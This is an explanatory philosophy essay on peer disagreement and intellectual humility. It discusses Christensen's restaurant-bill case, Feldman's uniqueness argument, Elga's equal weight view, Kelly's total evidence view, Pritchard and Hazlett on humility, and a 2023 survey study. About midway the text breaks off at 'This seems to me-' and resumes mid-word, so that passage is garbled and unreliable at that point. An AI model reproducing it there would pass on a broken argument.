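# Intellectual humility and peer disagreement: when should another person's dissent lower your confidence?

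## What is the problem of peer disagreement, and why does humility come into it?

Peer disagreement, a topic in the philosophy of knowledge and rational belief (epistemology), occurs when two people who seem equally able and equally informed consider the same question and reach opposite conclusions. At least one of them is wrong, but neither can tell which from their own reasoning alone. Philosophers disagree about what each person should then believe.

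In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Thomas Kelly traces this worry back to the ancient sceptics and also finds it in the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick held that if I have no more reason to suspect error in your mind than in mine, comparing our judgments leaves me in "a state of neutrality". The present debate took shape in the 2000s, largely in papers by Richard Feldman, David Christensen, Adam Elga and Kelly.

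### A restaurant bill

Much of the discussion goes back to a simple case in Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and four other people have finished dinner. You can all see the total, and you agree to add a 20% tip and split the whole cost evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each person owes $43. Your friend does it in her head and becomes highly confident that each owes $45. The two of you have done this for years and nearly always agree, and when you don't, she is right as often as you are. Neither of you is unusually tired tonight or has drunk more than the other, and neither felt less sure than usual.

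Christensen thinks it's clear that you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He also thinks, though he finds this slightly less obvious, that you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. Credence is your degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so 0.5 means you are undecided.

Even if you had good reason to be very sure of $43, her different answer should make you much less sure. Suppose each of you gets 99 sums in 100 right, and your errors are independent. The chance that you are right and she is wrong is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, and the chance that she is right and you are wrong is the same. The chance that you are both wrong is 0.0001. Once you learn that your answers differ, these are the only possibilities, so your credence in $43 should fall from 0.99 to just under 0.5.

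Sums are a special case because the bill determines the answer, so Christensen also describes two weather forecasters, whose work involves judgment as well as calculation. They have the same data, the same models and equally good records, but one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. He asks which of them they would have said beforehand was more likely to be mistaken if they disagreed in this way. Each would have said the chances were even, knowing that they would have convincing-looking reasoning of their own when the time came. Having that reasoning now is therefore no reason to change their estimate of who is mistaken.

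The restaurant case involves two kinds of evidence. The total and the tip rate are first-order evidence, which bears directly on the disputed question. Your friend's answer is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, gives an example that doesn't involve disagreement. A source you trust tells you that butter is healthier than margarine, and then you find out that the source makes money from butter. This gives you a reason to trust the source's claim less, but no new information about butter itself.

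Christensen admits in an interview with Marshall, in *Disagreement*, that higher-order evidence is odd. Suppose he reasons from premises to a conclusion, and a colleague who is better at logic accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. If the conclusion does follow, how can a fact about the colleague's psychology matter? Christensen still thinks he should lose confidence, because a person can't tell just by thinking harder whether they have made a mistake this time.

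### Who counts as a peer?

An epistemic peer is someone you judge as likely as you to be right about a given question if the two of you disagree. Elga (2007) uses this definition in *Reflection and Disagreement* and notes that it isn't the usual one. Gary Gutting, who introduced the term in 1982, applied it to people alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". Kelly added the condition that they know the evidence and arguments on the question equally well. Gutting's and Kelly's conditions concern what the two people have to work with, rather than how often you expect them to be right.

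Someone can count as a peer by Gutting's test but not by Elga's. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. Ann may well think Beth is as clever, careful and well informed as she is, which makes Beth her peer by Gutting's test. But they have already argued about whether humans have souls and about when doctors may withhold treatment from terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth was mostly wrong. She therefore expects the mistake about abortion to be Beth's too, so Beth is not her peer by Elga's test.

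Two people can also be equally likely to be right when their evidence differs. If two pollsters survey different but comparable samples, there is no reason to trust one over the other before the results come in. Or one person may know more while the other has more time to think, and these differences may cancel out.

"As likely to be right" can mean as likely overall or as likely given that the two of you disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes someone who is very confident that global warming is happening, and who thinks Taylor is just as likely to judge the matter correctly, since she knows the same facts about the expert consensus. Yet this person also thinks that if Taylor turned out to deny it, there would be a 95% chance that Taylor was the one who was wrong. Taylor is therefore an equal overall but not an equal given disagreement. Elga's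 definition is also about what you expect given disagreement, but he has you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question when you make the estimate. Without that restriction, anyone who was sure enough of a claim could disqualify every dissenter in advance.

The strictest definition comes from Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, who stipulate that peers share all their evidence and are equal in their abilities and dispositions for interpreting it. They concede that real people rarely if ever meet this standard. Biro and Lampert, in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, argue that strict peers couldn't disagree at all, because two people with identical evidence and equal abilities, who use those abilities equally well on the occasion, would have no reason to reach different answers. That seems right, but only because it assumes they use their abilities equally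 well on the occasion. People of equal skill make mistakes at different times. The friends in the restaurant are peers in this ordinary sense, and cases like theirs raise the problem of peer disagreement.

You can and should settle the sum by checking it on a phone, and nobody in the debate objects to that. Elga says everyone also agrees that one should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. They disagree about how much the mere fact of disagreement should change your confidence when you haven't heard the other person's reasoning, or have heard it and remain unconvinced. In the case of the sum, the question is what to believe before you check. Disagreements in philosophy and politics usually can't be settled by a check like this, so you may face the question all your life.

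Conciliationists hold that you must lower your confidence when a peer disagrees with you. The strong form of conciliationism is the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts for as much as your own. Defenders of steadfastness hold that you may sometimes keep your confidence unchanged. Kelly was at first a firm defender of steadfastness. He argued that if you have gone through the evidence thoroughly, the bare fact that a peer strongly disagrees does not tend to make your belief irrational. He later moved to the total evidence view, on which the right response depends on the first-order evidence and the opinions taken together.

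### Feldman's argument for suspending judgment

Feldman's *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* starts from a course he helped teach on rationality and religion. His students held very different religious views and were pleasant about it. Each kept their own belief while granting that the others' beliefs were reasonable too. Feldman asked whether that combination makes sense and concluded that it doesn't.

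1. The two sides are peers who have discussed the question fully and shared their evidence.
2. A body of evidence justifies at most one attitude toward a claim: believing it, disbelieving it or suspending judgment. This is the uniqueness thesis. It follows that the two sides can't both be reasonable.
3. Neither side has a good reason to think that the mistake is the other's.
4. So both should suspend judgment.

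Sharing evidence matters because people with different evidence can reasonably disagree. If you heard a forecast of rain last night and I heard a later one of sunshine, we will wake with different but equally sensible expectations. Once I tell you what I heard, it is hard to see how we could still disagree.

Feldman defends uniqueness with the example of a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and who knows that only one of them can be guilty. He argues that she should suspend judgment rather than pick one, because any evidence that Lefty is guilty is also evidence that Righty is innocent. One might object that two detectives could weigh the evidence differently, one giving more weight to Lefty's embezzlement and the other to Righty's suspected affair. Feldman answers that they can discuss any reasons they have for their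 weightings, and that without such reasons they have no good reason for their conclusions either.

An objection that is harder to answer is that each side may have evidence it can't share, such as a religious experience or a strong sense that the arguments favour its own view, so the claim that neither side has an advantage may be wrong. Feldman replies with an example. You and I are looking out of a window, and we know each other to be honest and to see about equally well. I seem to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and you see nobody there. Feldman thinks we should both suspend judgment once we have told each other what we see. My experience is evidence, but so is my knowledge that you had a contrary one, and I have no reason to prefer mine just because I had it.

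Feldman recognises that Uniqueness alone doesn't require both sides to suspend judgement. It is compatible with what he calls the hard line, that the evidence favours one side and the other side is being unreasonable. He accepts the hard line about astrology, but favours suspending judgement "at least for some range of hard cases". He admits that he can't say with complete clarity what separates those cases from astrology, though he suggests that in the hard cases the evidence was modest to begin with. He doesn't say whether the dispute about God is a hard case. This is a weakness, because a convinced theist or atheist can say that their dispute is like the one about astrology. Biro and Lampert report that Feldman later took a weaker position, close to Kelly's.

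### Does the evidence allow only one answer?

Uniqueness looks most plausible when there are only three attitudes to choose from. Kelly (2011) points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that three are too few for a general theory of compromise. An atheist and an agnostic, for example, have no attitude halfway between theirs to adopt. Credences make compromise possible, since 0.1 and 0.5 average to 0.3. But uniqueness then becomes the claim that any body of evidence fixes a single rational level of confidence in any given proposition, which Kelly calls "an extremely strong and unobvious claim".

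Kelly asks us to imagine that you have a credence of 0.7 in a hypothesis, which is perfectly reasonable on your evidence, and that you recognise a slightly lower credence would also have been reasonable. You then meet someone with the same evidence who holds that slightly lower credence and thinks yours is reasonable too. Kelly thinks you clearly don't have to move toward each other. A defender of equal weight can deny that this case is possible only by holding that even the smallest departure from the one correct credence is irrational. To agree, Bayesians, who model rational belief with the probability calculus, would have to say that there is exactly one rational set of credences to start from before any evidence comes in. Kelly remarks that even most hard-line Bayesians would find this too extreme.

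This weakens the step in Feldman's argument from shared evidence to the conclusion that someone has been unreasonable, but it does less damage to conciliationism in general. Christensen already doubted in 2007 that permissiveness could excuse people from listening to each other. He describes two doctors with the same patient and the same data. One has a credence of 0.65 in theory A because it is simpler, and the other has a credence of 0.65 in theory B because it fits the data a bit better. If A is true, the best treatment is excruciating. Christensen finds it absurd for the first doctor to admit that her colleague's opinion has just as much support as her own, yet choose the painful treatment because her own opinion is hers.

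At that time Christensen still found uniqueness attractive. He has since told Marshall that he has completely changed his mind about how closely it is tied to conciliationism. He now thinks a peer's dissent casts doubt on your reliability, even if you have been perfectly rational. In the forecasting example, an oracle might assure you and the other forecaster that both of your forecasts were perfectly rational responses to the data. If the other forecaster has been right as often as you on the days when you differed, you still have reason to be less confident of rain.

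This seems to me-

et Kelly's objection where two people are far apart. It is less clear what follows for his own example, in which the credences differ by a hair and hardly anyone has a track record fine enough to tell 0.7 from 0.68. Elga, for his part, states the equal weight view in a form that takes no stand on uniqueness.

### Where humility comes in

Feldman ends by admitting that his conclusion may be distressing, since it leaves many deeply held convictions unjustified, his own included. But he also likes that it "calls for a kind of humility", since it requires us to admit that we don't know the truth about some hard questions. He says that keeping a conviction after discovering that a peer has an equally strong contrary insight looks more like stubbornness than anything else. Christensen talks about epistemic modesty in the same way. He told Marshall that he wants his pilot to show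 it when there are signs of oxygen deprivation, and his doctor to show it when equally experienced colleagues would treat him differently.

Intellectual humility means being aware of one's intellectual limitations and responding to them well, though accounts differ on what responding well involves. Conciliationists appeal to humility because a peer's dissent is evidence that you may have run into one of your limitations, and lowering your confidence is an obvious way to respond. Christensen gives the name "Minimal Humility" to a principle that few people would reject. Suppose you form an opinion after a few minutes' casual thought while high, and then learn that 100 smarter, better-informed and sober people have independently thought hard about the question and all reject your view. Under the principle, you can't rationally keep your belief. But this case involves many people who are better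 placed than you to judge, so the principle doesn't settle how to respond to a single equal.

Feldman doesn't use humility as a premise either. He concludes that we should suspend judgment from uniqueness and the lack of any advantage on either side, and only then observes that this result is humble. Someone who rejects his argument can still value humility, and can suspect people who give way of a different vice. Kelly suggests that if disagreement isn't a good reason to change one's mind, our tendency to drift toward other people's opinions might show "a somewhat craven desire to adhere to orthodoxy for orthodoxy's sake".

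## Must you give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own?

Elga argues that you must give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend watch a race between two horses, and you regard her as just as good a judge of races as you are. You become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that Horse B won. If you could now reasonably be 70% confident that you are right, you would have some evidence that you're the better judge, because you'd have reason to think you got this race right and she got it wrong. Elga finds that absurd, since all you have learned is that the two of you disagree.

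Giving your own opinion extra weight looks worse over a long series of races. Suppose you and your friend disagree about 100 independent races, and you may be 70% confident that you're right each time. You should then be more than 99.99% sure that you were right about most of them, and so practically certain that you're the better judge, though nobody has told you who won any of the races. Your friend could use the same disagreements to become practically certain that she is the better judge. Elga adds that it makes no difference if you did judge the races better, because comparing your verdicts with hers gives you no evidence that you did.

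Elga argues that when you and an equally reliable friend disagree about a race, you should be 50% confident that you're right. Any other figure would let you decide that one of you is the better judge without independently checking who was right. That would be like testing your colour vision on a series of red walls, with no other check on their colour, and counting a success each time one looks red. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nobody thinks it's a real test.

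### Setting your own reasoning aside

The name "equal weight" is slightly misleading, because Elga's refined version of the view covers people you consider better or worse judges than yourself, as well as peers. On this version, you should set aside your reasoning on the issue and ask how likely you are to be the one who is right if the two of you disagree in circumstances like these. Elga calls the answer your prior conditional probability, and it is how confident you should be that you are right once the disagreement has happened. Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you'd have said that in a hot-weather disagreement there was an 80% chance that the mistake was hers. When such a disagreement happens, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong.

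Elga's "prior" assessment of your friend's reliability is what you think of it now, leaving out your reasoning about the disputed question. It doesn't have to come earlier, since you may have made up your mind about the issue years before you met her. The circumstances you take into account can include how much coffee each of you has drunk, or that the sum involves carrying a lot of ones and your friend tends to forget hers, but not the steps by which you reached your answer. If they included those steps, the view would amount to taking account of everything you know, and it would no longer rule anything out.

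Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, turns this restriction into a principle, Independence. When you judge how reliable a dissenter is, you may not rely on your own reasoning about the disputed question. He thinks conciliationists and defenders of steadfastness disagree mainly about this principle. Without a rule like this, a layman could dismiss a whole field of experts just because they disagree with him.

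A simple model shows how much work Independence does. It is only an illustration. Suppose a question has two possible answers, you get such questions right with probability r1, the other person gets them right with probability r2, and your errors are independent. You disagree only when exactly one of you is right, so:

P(you are right, given that you disagree) = r1(1 − r2) / [r1(1 − r2) + r2(1 − r1)]

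If r1 and r2 are equal, the answer is 0.5, however reliable you both are. If your own reliability is 0.8, the answer depends on the other person's reliability as follows.

| Their reliability | Your probability of being right after they disagree |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 |

Independence restricts which reliability estimates you may use. Suppose you work through the problem, feel 99% sure of your answer, and use 0.99 for r1 instead of 0.8. If someone with a reliability of 0.8 disagreed, your confidence would fall only to 0.96, and her dissent would hardly matter. Independence rules this out because your 99% confidence comes from the reasoning that her dissent calls into question.

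### The absurd bill

Independence seems to give the wrong result when a peer says something ridiculous. If you and your friend split the bill for a modest dinner, and you calculate $28 each while she calculates $280, surely you don't have to treat the two answers as equally likely.

Elga agrees that you don't have to give a peer's answer equal weight when it strikes you as insane. Beforehand, you would have said that the two of you were equally likely to be right if you disagreed. But if her answer struck you as insane, you would probably have said that she had most likely made a mistake. This is a judgment about a type of disagreement, and you can make it without doing the sum.

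If she finds your answer just as insane, Elga says your response should depend on how you'd have expected such clashes to turn out. If you've had many of them and each of you has had to back down about half the time, you should be undecided. Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, finds this deeply implausible. He discusses a version in which the friend's figure for one share is more than the whole bill, and he thinks you can just see that this is false, whatever your record. He still accepts equal weight for ordinary sums, where you can't just see the answer and have to rely on memory and calculation. The intuition is strong, but I suspect that's because such a record is so hard to imagine. Someone who had been wrong in half the cases where an answer struck them as insane would have good reason to distrust that feeling.

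In a related case from Christensen, you work out the shares on paper, check them, run them through a calculator several times, and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to do the same and announces $45. Most people think you can stay confident. Christensen agrees, and argues that this respects Independence. Two people who check so carefully almost never reach different answers, so one of you is probably joking, lying, or in no state to pay attention. You can rule these things out much better for yourself than for her. This reasoning doesn't use the figure $43, and you could have gone through it before the bill arrived. With a quick mental sum, by contrast, the likely explanation is an ordinary slip, and you can't rule that out for yourself.

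### Would you have to give up every controversial opinion?

Elga also raises an objection he calls the problem of spinelessness. You probably have clever, well-informed friends on every side of the big political and philosophical questions. If each of their opinions counts for as much as yours, it seems you must suspend judgment on nearly everything that matters. A related worry is about self-trust. If you have 99 peers on some question, your own careful thinking gets only a hundredth of the total weight, and you could just poll them instead.

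Elga accepts the second result when the 99 really are peers who reached their answers independently. If they all got a different answer from you to a sum, you should become extremely confident that they're right. The model shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If everyone has a reliability of 0.7 and two people independently reach the answer opposite to yours, your probability of being right is 0.3.

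Elga answers the charge of spinelessness by arguing that you have fewer peers than you think. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of politics. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about souls, rights and other related questions, so she doesn't count her as a peer about abortion, and presumably Beth thinks the same of Ann. Neither has to give the other's opinion equal weight. A long multiplication is different, because you can assess someone's arithmetic without relying on any opinion about the product.

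Elga denies that this is a licence to ignore your opponents. People rarely agree with their own side about everything, and a friend who differs from you a little on the surrounding issues may be almost as likely as you to be right about a new one. If so, her dissent should lower your confidence substantially. If Ann and Beth agreed on most of politics and differed only about abortion and a few related questions, Ann might have to give Beth's opinion significant weight. But Elga accepts that in practice you will defer most to people who already think like you, and that if you think someone is wrong often enough, their disagreement should make you *more* confident, as in the last row of the table.

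A critic could go further and treat the whole cluster of issues as one disputed question. Independence would then require Ann to set aside her views on souls and rights as well, so she could no longer count Beth's answers on those issues as evidence that Beth is unreliable. Elga replies that once Ann has set this much aside, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Ann may still admire Beth's mathematics or taste in films, but she would have to use her own ethical views to judge how far such talents carry over to ethics. The equal weight view therefore gives no verdict on the cluster.

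I think this reply means that Ann doesn't have to suspend judgment if there is no verdict, but it doesn't entitle her to stay confident. She also formed her low opinion of Beth much as the bad judge at the racecourse formed hers of her friend, by noting a series of disagreements and concluding that the other person had made most of the mistakes. Elga could say that the racegoer began with good reason to think her friend an equal, whereas Ann never had good reason to think Beth her equal in ethics. That difference is real, but Ann has no independent reason to think herself the better judge of ethics either.

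Beth's opinion can count even if she isn't your peer. Chen and Worsnip, in a handbook chapter on disagreement and higher-order evidence, point out that dissent is also a kind of testimony. If a generally reliable person believes that a claim is false, that is some evidence against the claim itself, even if she is less reliable than you. In the model, if your reliability is 0.8, dissent from someone with a reliability of 0.6 still lowers your confidence from 0.8 to 0.73. Elga's reply therefore means that you don't have to split the difference with most of your opponents, but you can disregard them completely only if you have reason to think that they do no better than chance.

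### Kelly's defence of the original evidence

In 2005 Kelly rejected the idea that peers who disagree are in symmetrical positions. They may be equally clever and equally well informed, but if one has judged the evidence well and the other badly, that difference is relevant. You don't have to think you're the better judge in general, since one of two equally skilled chess players sometimes wins easily. On this view, what you may reasonably believe typically depends on whether you actually read the evidence correctly.

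Kelly also worried about counting the same evidence twice. An insurer who knows only that a driver is a teenager has reason to expect recklessness. If the insurer knew exactly how recklessly she drove, her age would add nothing. Similarly, if you've already weighed all the evidence behind your peer's belief, perhaps the fact that she believes it adds nothing. He didn't think this settled the matter. One weakness in the comparison is that the insurer has the facts about the driver, whereas you have only your own reading of the evidence, which may be wrong.

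Kelly later gave up much of this position. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. By the end she ought to be less confident, even though the proof is good. So the first colleague's verdict should have lowered her confidence at least a little, because if no single verdict lowered it, she would end as sure as she began. Kelly now says that giving a peer no weight is in effect being certain that the mistake is the peer's. This is a large concession. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that if evidence about your own possible errors should affect what you believe about the disputed question at all, conciliationism probably follows.

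Kelly still rejects equal weight, even when he grants uniqueness for the sake of argument. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You see this and hold 0.2, while your peer misreads the evidence and holds 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that you should move up somewhat, but he finds it implausible that you should have to move as far as the person who made the mistake. After you compare notes, you both have the original evidence and know what each of you concluded from it. If you must always move to the midpoint, the original evidence no longer affects what credence you should end up with.

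Another case is more awkward for the equal weight view. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but you and your peer both misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Following the view, you both move to 0.8, which now seems to be the reasonable credence for each of you, although neither of you has reasoned well and the evidence tells against the claim. Kelly doubts that rational belief is "so easy to come by". He adds that if opinions alone determine what is reasonable for two people to believe, they should do the same for one. Any competent person who holds 0.7 would then be reasonable simply because they hold it.

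On Kelly's total evidence view, two equally weighty opposing opinions move you toward the middle, but the original evidence still counts. So when you hold 0.2 and your peer holds 0.8, you should end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. Kelly gives no formula for the exact point. Sometimes the original evidence dominates, as when you know the total of a bill and a friend claims that one share is more than that. The friend's opinion then counts for almost nothing. But each extra peer adds to the evidence from opinion while the original evidence stays the same, so with enough peers the original evidence hardly matters. If many reliable people independently made the same mistake, it would typically be reasonable for them to believe the false conclusion after comparing notes.

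The number of people who hold a view is good evidence only if they reached it separately. Kelly cites the observation that philosophers of one generation who trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while their contemporaries at Harvard mostly rejected it. Presumably their teachers influenced them, so the number of people on each side is much weaker evidence than it seems.

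Kelly agrees with Elga about the horse race, but for a different reason. How the finish looked to each of you is evidence, and your combined evidence favours neither horse. Elga's argument about the 100 races works only if you give yourself the same advantage in every disagreement, and Kelly never says that you may. On his view, whether you should think the mistake is yours or your friend's depends on what the evidence supports in each disagreement.

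Kelly also thinks that disagreements can sometimes show that a person isn't your peer. Suppose another student seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar, but over the term you find that she defends her views with flimsy arguments and has no good answers to objections. Kelly says you may reasonably stop regarding her as a peer, provided her arguments really are flimsy and you aren't too dogmatic to see their merits. That seems right to me, although the example is persuasive partly because you've heard her arguments, whereas in the racecourse example you knew only the other person's verdicts.

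### Can you tell which of you judged well?

The seminar case depends entirely on that proviso. Kelly admits that you might not be able to tell whether you meet it, but he insists that meeting it still matters. Conciliationists reply that a difference you can't detect can't help you decide what to believe.

Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, argues from a premise Kelly accepts, that how you should revise your credence depends only on what your evidence supports. Suppose your credence is 0.2, and this is correct, but an equally able person looks at the same evidence and arrives at 0.8. Your evidence now doesn't show that she is the one who misread it. If it did, you could ignore her, and Kelly no longer thinks you can. So you can't appeal to having judged better when you revise, even though you did.

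Kelly's best answer is that a person who judges well sometimes directly recognises what the evidence supports, and so has more reason to trust their own judgment than the other person has to trust theirs. Cohen replies that you can recognise only what you know, and that once your peer dissents you no longer know you were right. Even having better grounds for trusting yourself than your peer has for trusting herself would not be enough. You may have better grounds for trusting your thermometer than I have for trusting mine, but that doesn't entitle you to prefer your reading if you have no idea how well mine is working.

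When both peers misread the evidence, Christensen says that splitting the difference is still the right response to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion, but isn't meant to correct earlier mistakes. The two people who meet at 0.8 have responded correctly to each other, but their belief is still unreasonable because they misread the evidence they started with. This also answers the case of the person who has only their own opinion to go on, since they can't use it to check their reasoning the way they could use someone else's.

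Cohen objects that this leaves the equal weight view without an account of what someone who has misread the evidence should end up believing. He is unsure how to fill the gap, but one possibility is that your peer at 0.8 should move to 0.2, because both the original evidence and your opinion support that credence. You would move to 0.5 even though you had judged correctly, so her final credence would fit the original evidence better than yours. Cohen accepts this result because you are the one who has received misleading evidence. But he concedes that she couldn't know that 0.2 was the right credence for her. Neither of you can tell which of you should move to 0.5 and which should move to 0.2.

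## When does owning your limitations require lower confidence?

Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues argue in *Intellectual Humility* (2015) that humility is the right stance toward your limitations, just as proper pride is the right stance toward your strengths. Intellectual limitations include gaps in your knowledge, a bad memory, weak maths, and habits such as jumping to conclusions. A humble person notices and owns a limitation when it matters, without constantly dwelling on it.

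Owning a limitation means recognizing that you have it and what harm it causes, admitting it to others, caring about it, and feeling regret rather than hostility when someone points it out. If a dean knows he is terrible at budgets but blames the recession when he overspends, he has noticed his limitation without owning it.

Other philosophers think humility is having a low opinion of your own abilities, or not caring much about your status. Whitcomb and colleagues answer the second view with the example of Professor P, a gifted philosopher who loves knowledge and never thinks about status, but who covers up his mistakes or explains them away. He seems to lack humility.

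Whitcomb and colleagues also say that people would expect a humble person to be more likely to revise a cherished belief, or hold it less confidently, when she learns of a defeater, meaning a reason to think the belief false or to distrust her grounds for it. People would also expect her confidence to tend to match her evidence. Whitcomb and colleagues say only that these predictions are plausible and that their account explains why.

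This suggests an argument for conciliationism:

1. A humble person responds well to evidence that she has run into one of her limitations.
2. A peer's disagreement is evidence of this kind, because it suggests that she has made a mistake.
3. Responding well to such evidence means lowering her confidence in the disputed claim.
4. So a humble person lowers her confidence when a peer disagrees.

An argument from humility to conciliationism must assume that it's irrational not to respond to a peer's dissent as a humble person would. The limitations-owning account also isn't enough by itself, because its prediction about defeaters applies only if a peer's dissent is a defeater, and defenders of steadfastness deny that it always is.

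### Can you be humble without budging?

Duncan Pritchard rejects premise 3. On his account, humility lies in how you treat other people and their opinions, and why. When a peer disagrees, a humble person rechecks her evidence, considers the peer's reasons, discusses the question respectfully and is willing to change her mind. She does this out of respect for others and love of the truth. Pritchard argues that she can do all this and remain exactly as confident as before.

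He limits the claim to considered beliefs, meaning those whose grounds you have thought about or could easily produce. He agrees that if a peer's dissent shows you don't really know why you believe something, you'd usually be wise to lower your confidence until you do.

Pritchard prefers this account to one on which humility is accurate self-assessment, because an arrogant person can assess herself accurately. An exceptionally able thinker could recognise her own fallibility, correctly judge that everyone around her is more fallible, and dismiss their opinions with contempt. One could reply that owning your limitations includes treating other people well, but Pritchard says the limitations-owning account would then support conciliationism no more than his own does.

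Pritchard's humble person can re-examine her evidence sincerely even if she doesn't expect her confidence to change, because she will lower it if she finds a flaw. Pilots similarly go through a checklist before every flight without suspecting that anything is wrong with the plane.

But pilots do this before every flight, whereas Pritchard's believer re-examines her evidence because someone disagreed. It's hard to see why she should if the disagreement hasn't made a mistake any more likely. Suppose she is 95% sure of her sum both before and after she hears her friend's answer. A recheck has at best a one-in-twenty chance of finding an error, the same as a minute earlier, when she saw no need to recheck. She might do it out of courtesy, but courtesy has nothing to do with her limitations. If she rechecks because her friend's answer makes an error more likely, she should be less sure while she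 does it.

Pritchard is still right that someone who stays steadfast in a disagreement can be respectful, curious and free of conceit. If she is wrong to stay so confident, her mistake may be in how she weighs evidence rather than in her character.

### Doubting your belief without giving it up

In *Higher-Order Epistemic Attitudes and Intellectual Humility*, Hazlett describes humility as having the right attitudes about how good your own beliefs are. He thinks that when a peer disagrees with you, you may have to stop thinking that your belief is reasonable, but you don't always have to give up the belief.

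Hazlett's example is Julia, a theist, and Maria, an atheist, who regard each other as peers and have argued at length without reaching agreement. He stipulates that their shared evidence supports theism, that Julia has seen this, and that an anti-clerical prejudice has misled Maria. Julia can't tell which of them has judged the evidence well, so she suspends judgment about whether her belief is reasonable. She goes on believing in God, and Hazlett thinks both attitudes are reasonable.

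Feldman's argument for suspending judgment depends on the principle that if you suspend judgment about whether a belief is reasonable for you, you should suspend judgment about the claim itself. Hazlett rejects this principle but is more sympathetic to a weaker one, on which you should drop a belief if you reasonably think that it's *un*reasonable. He describes a chemist, Wendy, whose colleague tells her that half the university's litmus strips are worthless. She concludes that it would be unreasonable to trust her reading, so she gives it up. Julia has no view on whether her belief is reasonable, so the weaker principle doesn't require her to drop it.

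Julia doesn't contradict herself. Hazlett points out that nobody can believe "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining" and be right, whereas Julia could be right about both things she thinks. He adds that he believes the Red Sox will win their division but has no view on whether he knows it. That example doesn't help much, because knowledge is a higher standard than reasonable belief, and people often believe things they don't claim to know. It would be much stranger to say, "The Red Sox will win, but I have no idea whether my evidence supports that."

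Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, suggests that you can't be justified in believing something if you know that you aren't justified in believing that you're justified. This principle would count against Julia once she realises that she ought to have no view about her own justification. But Weatherson later became less sure of the principle, so it doesn't settle the question.

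A more practical problem is that Julia can't use Hazlett's permission to keep her belief. She has that permission, and Maria doesn't, because Julia's evidence in fact supports her belief. But Julia has no view about whether it does, so she can't tell which of them has the permission.

The combination looks even worse when someone has to act. A nurse who says "The dose is 10 mg, but I have no idea whether my calculation is any better than my colleague's" shouldn't give the injection. Julia's case may seem easier to accept because religious belief often involves a commitment that doesn't change with credence. If so, her case doesn't show that she may keep a high credence.

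### What a good forecaster has already allowed for

People sometimes answer a dissenter by saying they already know they make mistakes. Whether this is a good answer depends on what their credence already takes into account.

Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions that are all about equally hard, and she knows that she gets 80% of them right. A credence of 0.8 in today's answer already allows for her general fallibility, but if her credence is 0.95, owning her limitations means lowering it to 0.8 whether or not anyone disagrees.

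Now suppose that she has a colleague who is also right 80% of the time, and that their last 100 questions turned out like this:

| | Colleague right | Colleague wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Forecaster wrong** | 10 | 10 |

She and her colleague agreed on 80 questions, and she was right about 70 of those, or 87.5%. They disagreed on 20, and she was right about half. Before she hears his answer, her confidence in her own should be 0.8, her accuracy across all 100 questions, because she doesn't know whether they agree on this one. Her confidence should rise to 0.875 if he agrees and fall to 0.5 if he disagrees.

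A person's credence of 0.8 can account for the possibility that a colleague will disagree without accounting for the news that he has. A peer could always disagree with you, so you learn nothing new from the possibility alone. *More Hope for Conciliationism* similarly distinguishes a general risk of error from evidence that someone has actually made one.

The overconfident forecaster needs to correct for her overconfidence and, separately, for her colleague's disagreement. If she lowers her confidence from 0.95 to 0.8 when he disagrees, she has only corrected the overconfidence she had before he spoke. She still hasn't taken his disagreement into account, though she may feel that she has been humble enough.

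Sometimes dissent provides little or no new information. If a forecaster has 0.8 confidence in a prediction and a contrarian who contradicts all her forecasts disagrees, she should stay at 0.8, because he would have disagreed whether or not she was right. And if she settled on 0.8 only after reading that her field was evenly divided, one more dissenter from that field should hardly change her confidence.

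### Do humble people conciliate?

Even if humility doesn't logically require conciliation, the two might tend to go together. Beebe and Matheson tested this in a 2023 paper by giving 200 American undergraduates five stories about peers who disagree over a restaurant bill, a horse race, a possibly forged painting, sports trivia or religion. For each story, the students chose whether to stay just as confident, become less confident, become agnostic or switch to the other person's answer. They also rated how much reason the disagreement gave someone to question their original judgment. Students most often chose to keep the belief but with less confidence, except in the religion story, where they most often chose to stay just as confident.

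The students also filled in three questionnaires on intellectual humility. Those who gave more conciliatory answers tended to score higher on two of them, the Comprehensive and General scales. They didn't score higher overall on the Limitations-Owning scale, which Whitcomb and colleagues helped to develop. This is awkward for the argument from humility, since the limitations-owning account seemed to suit it best.

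That scale treats it as a lack of humility to agree that a weakness in one area makes you doubt your abilities in others, yet students who agreed with this item gave more conciliatory answers. Beebe and Matheson suggest that such doubt may be a proper awareness of one's fallibility.

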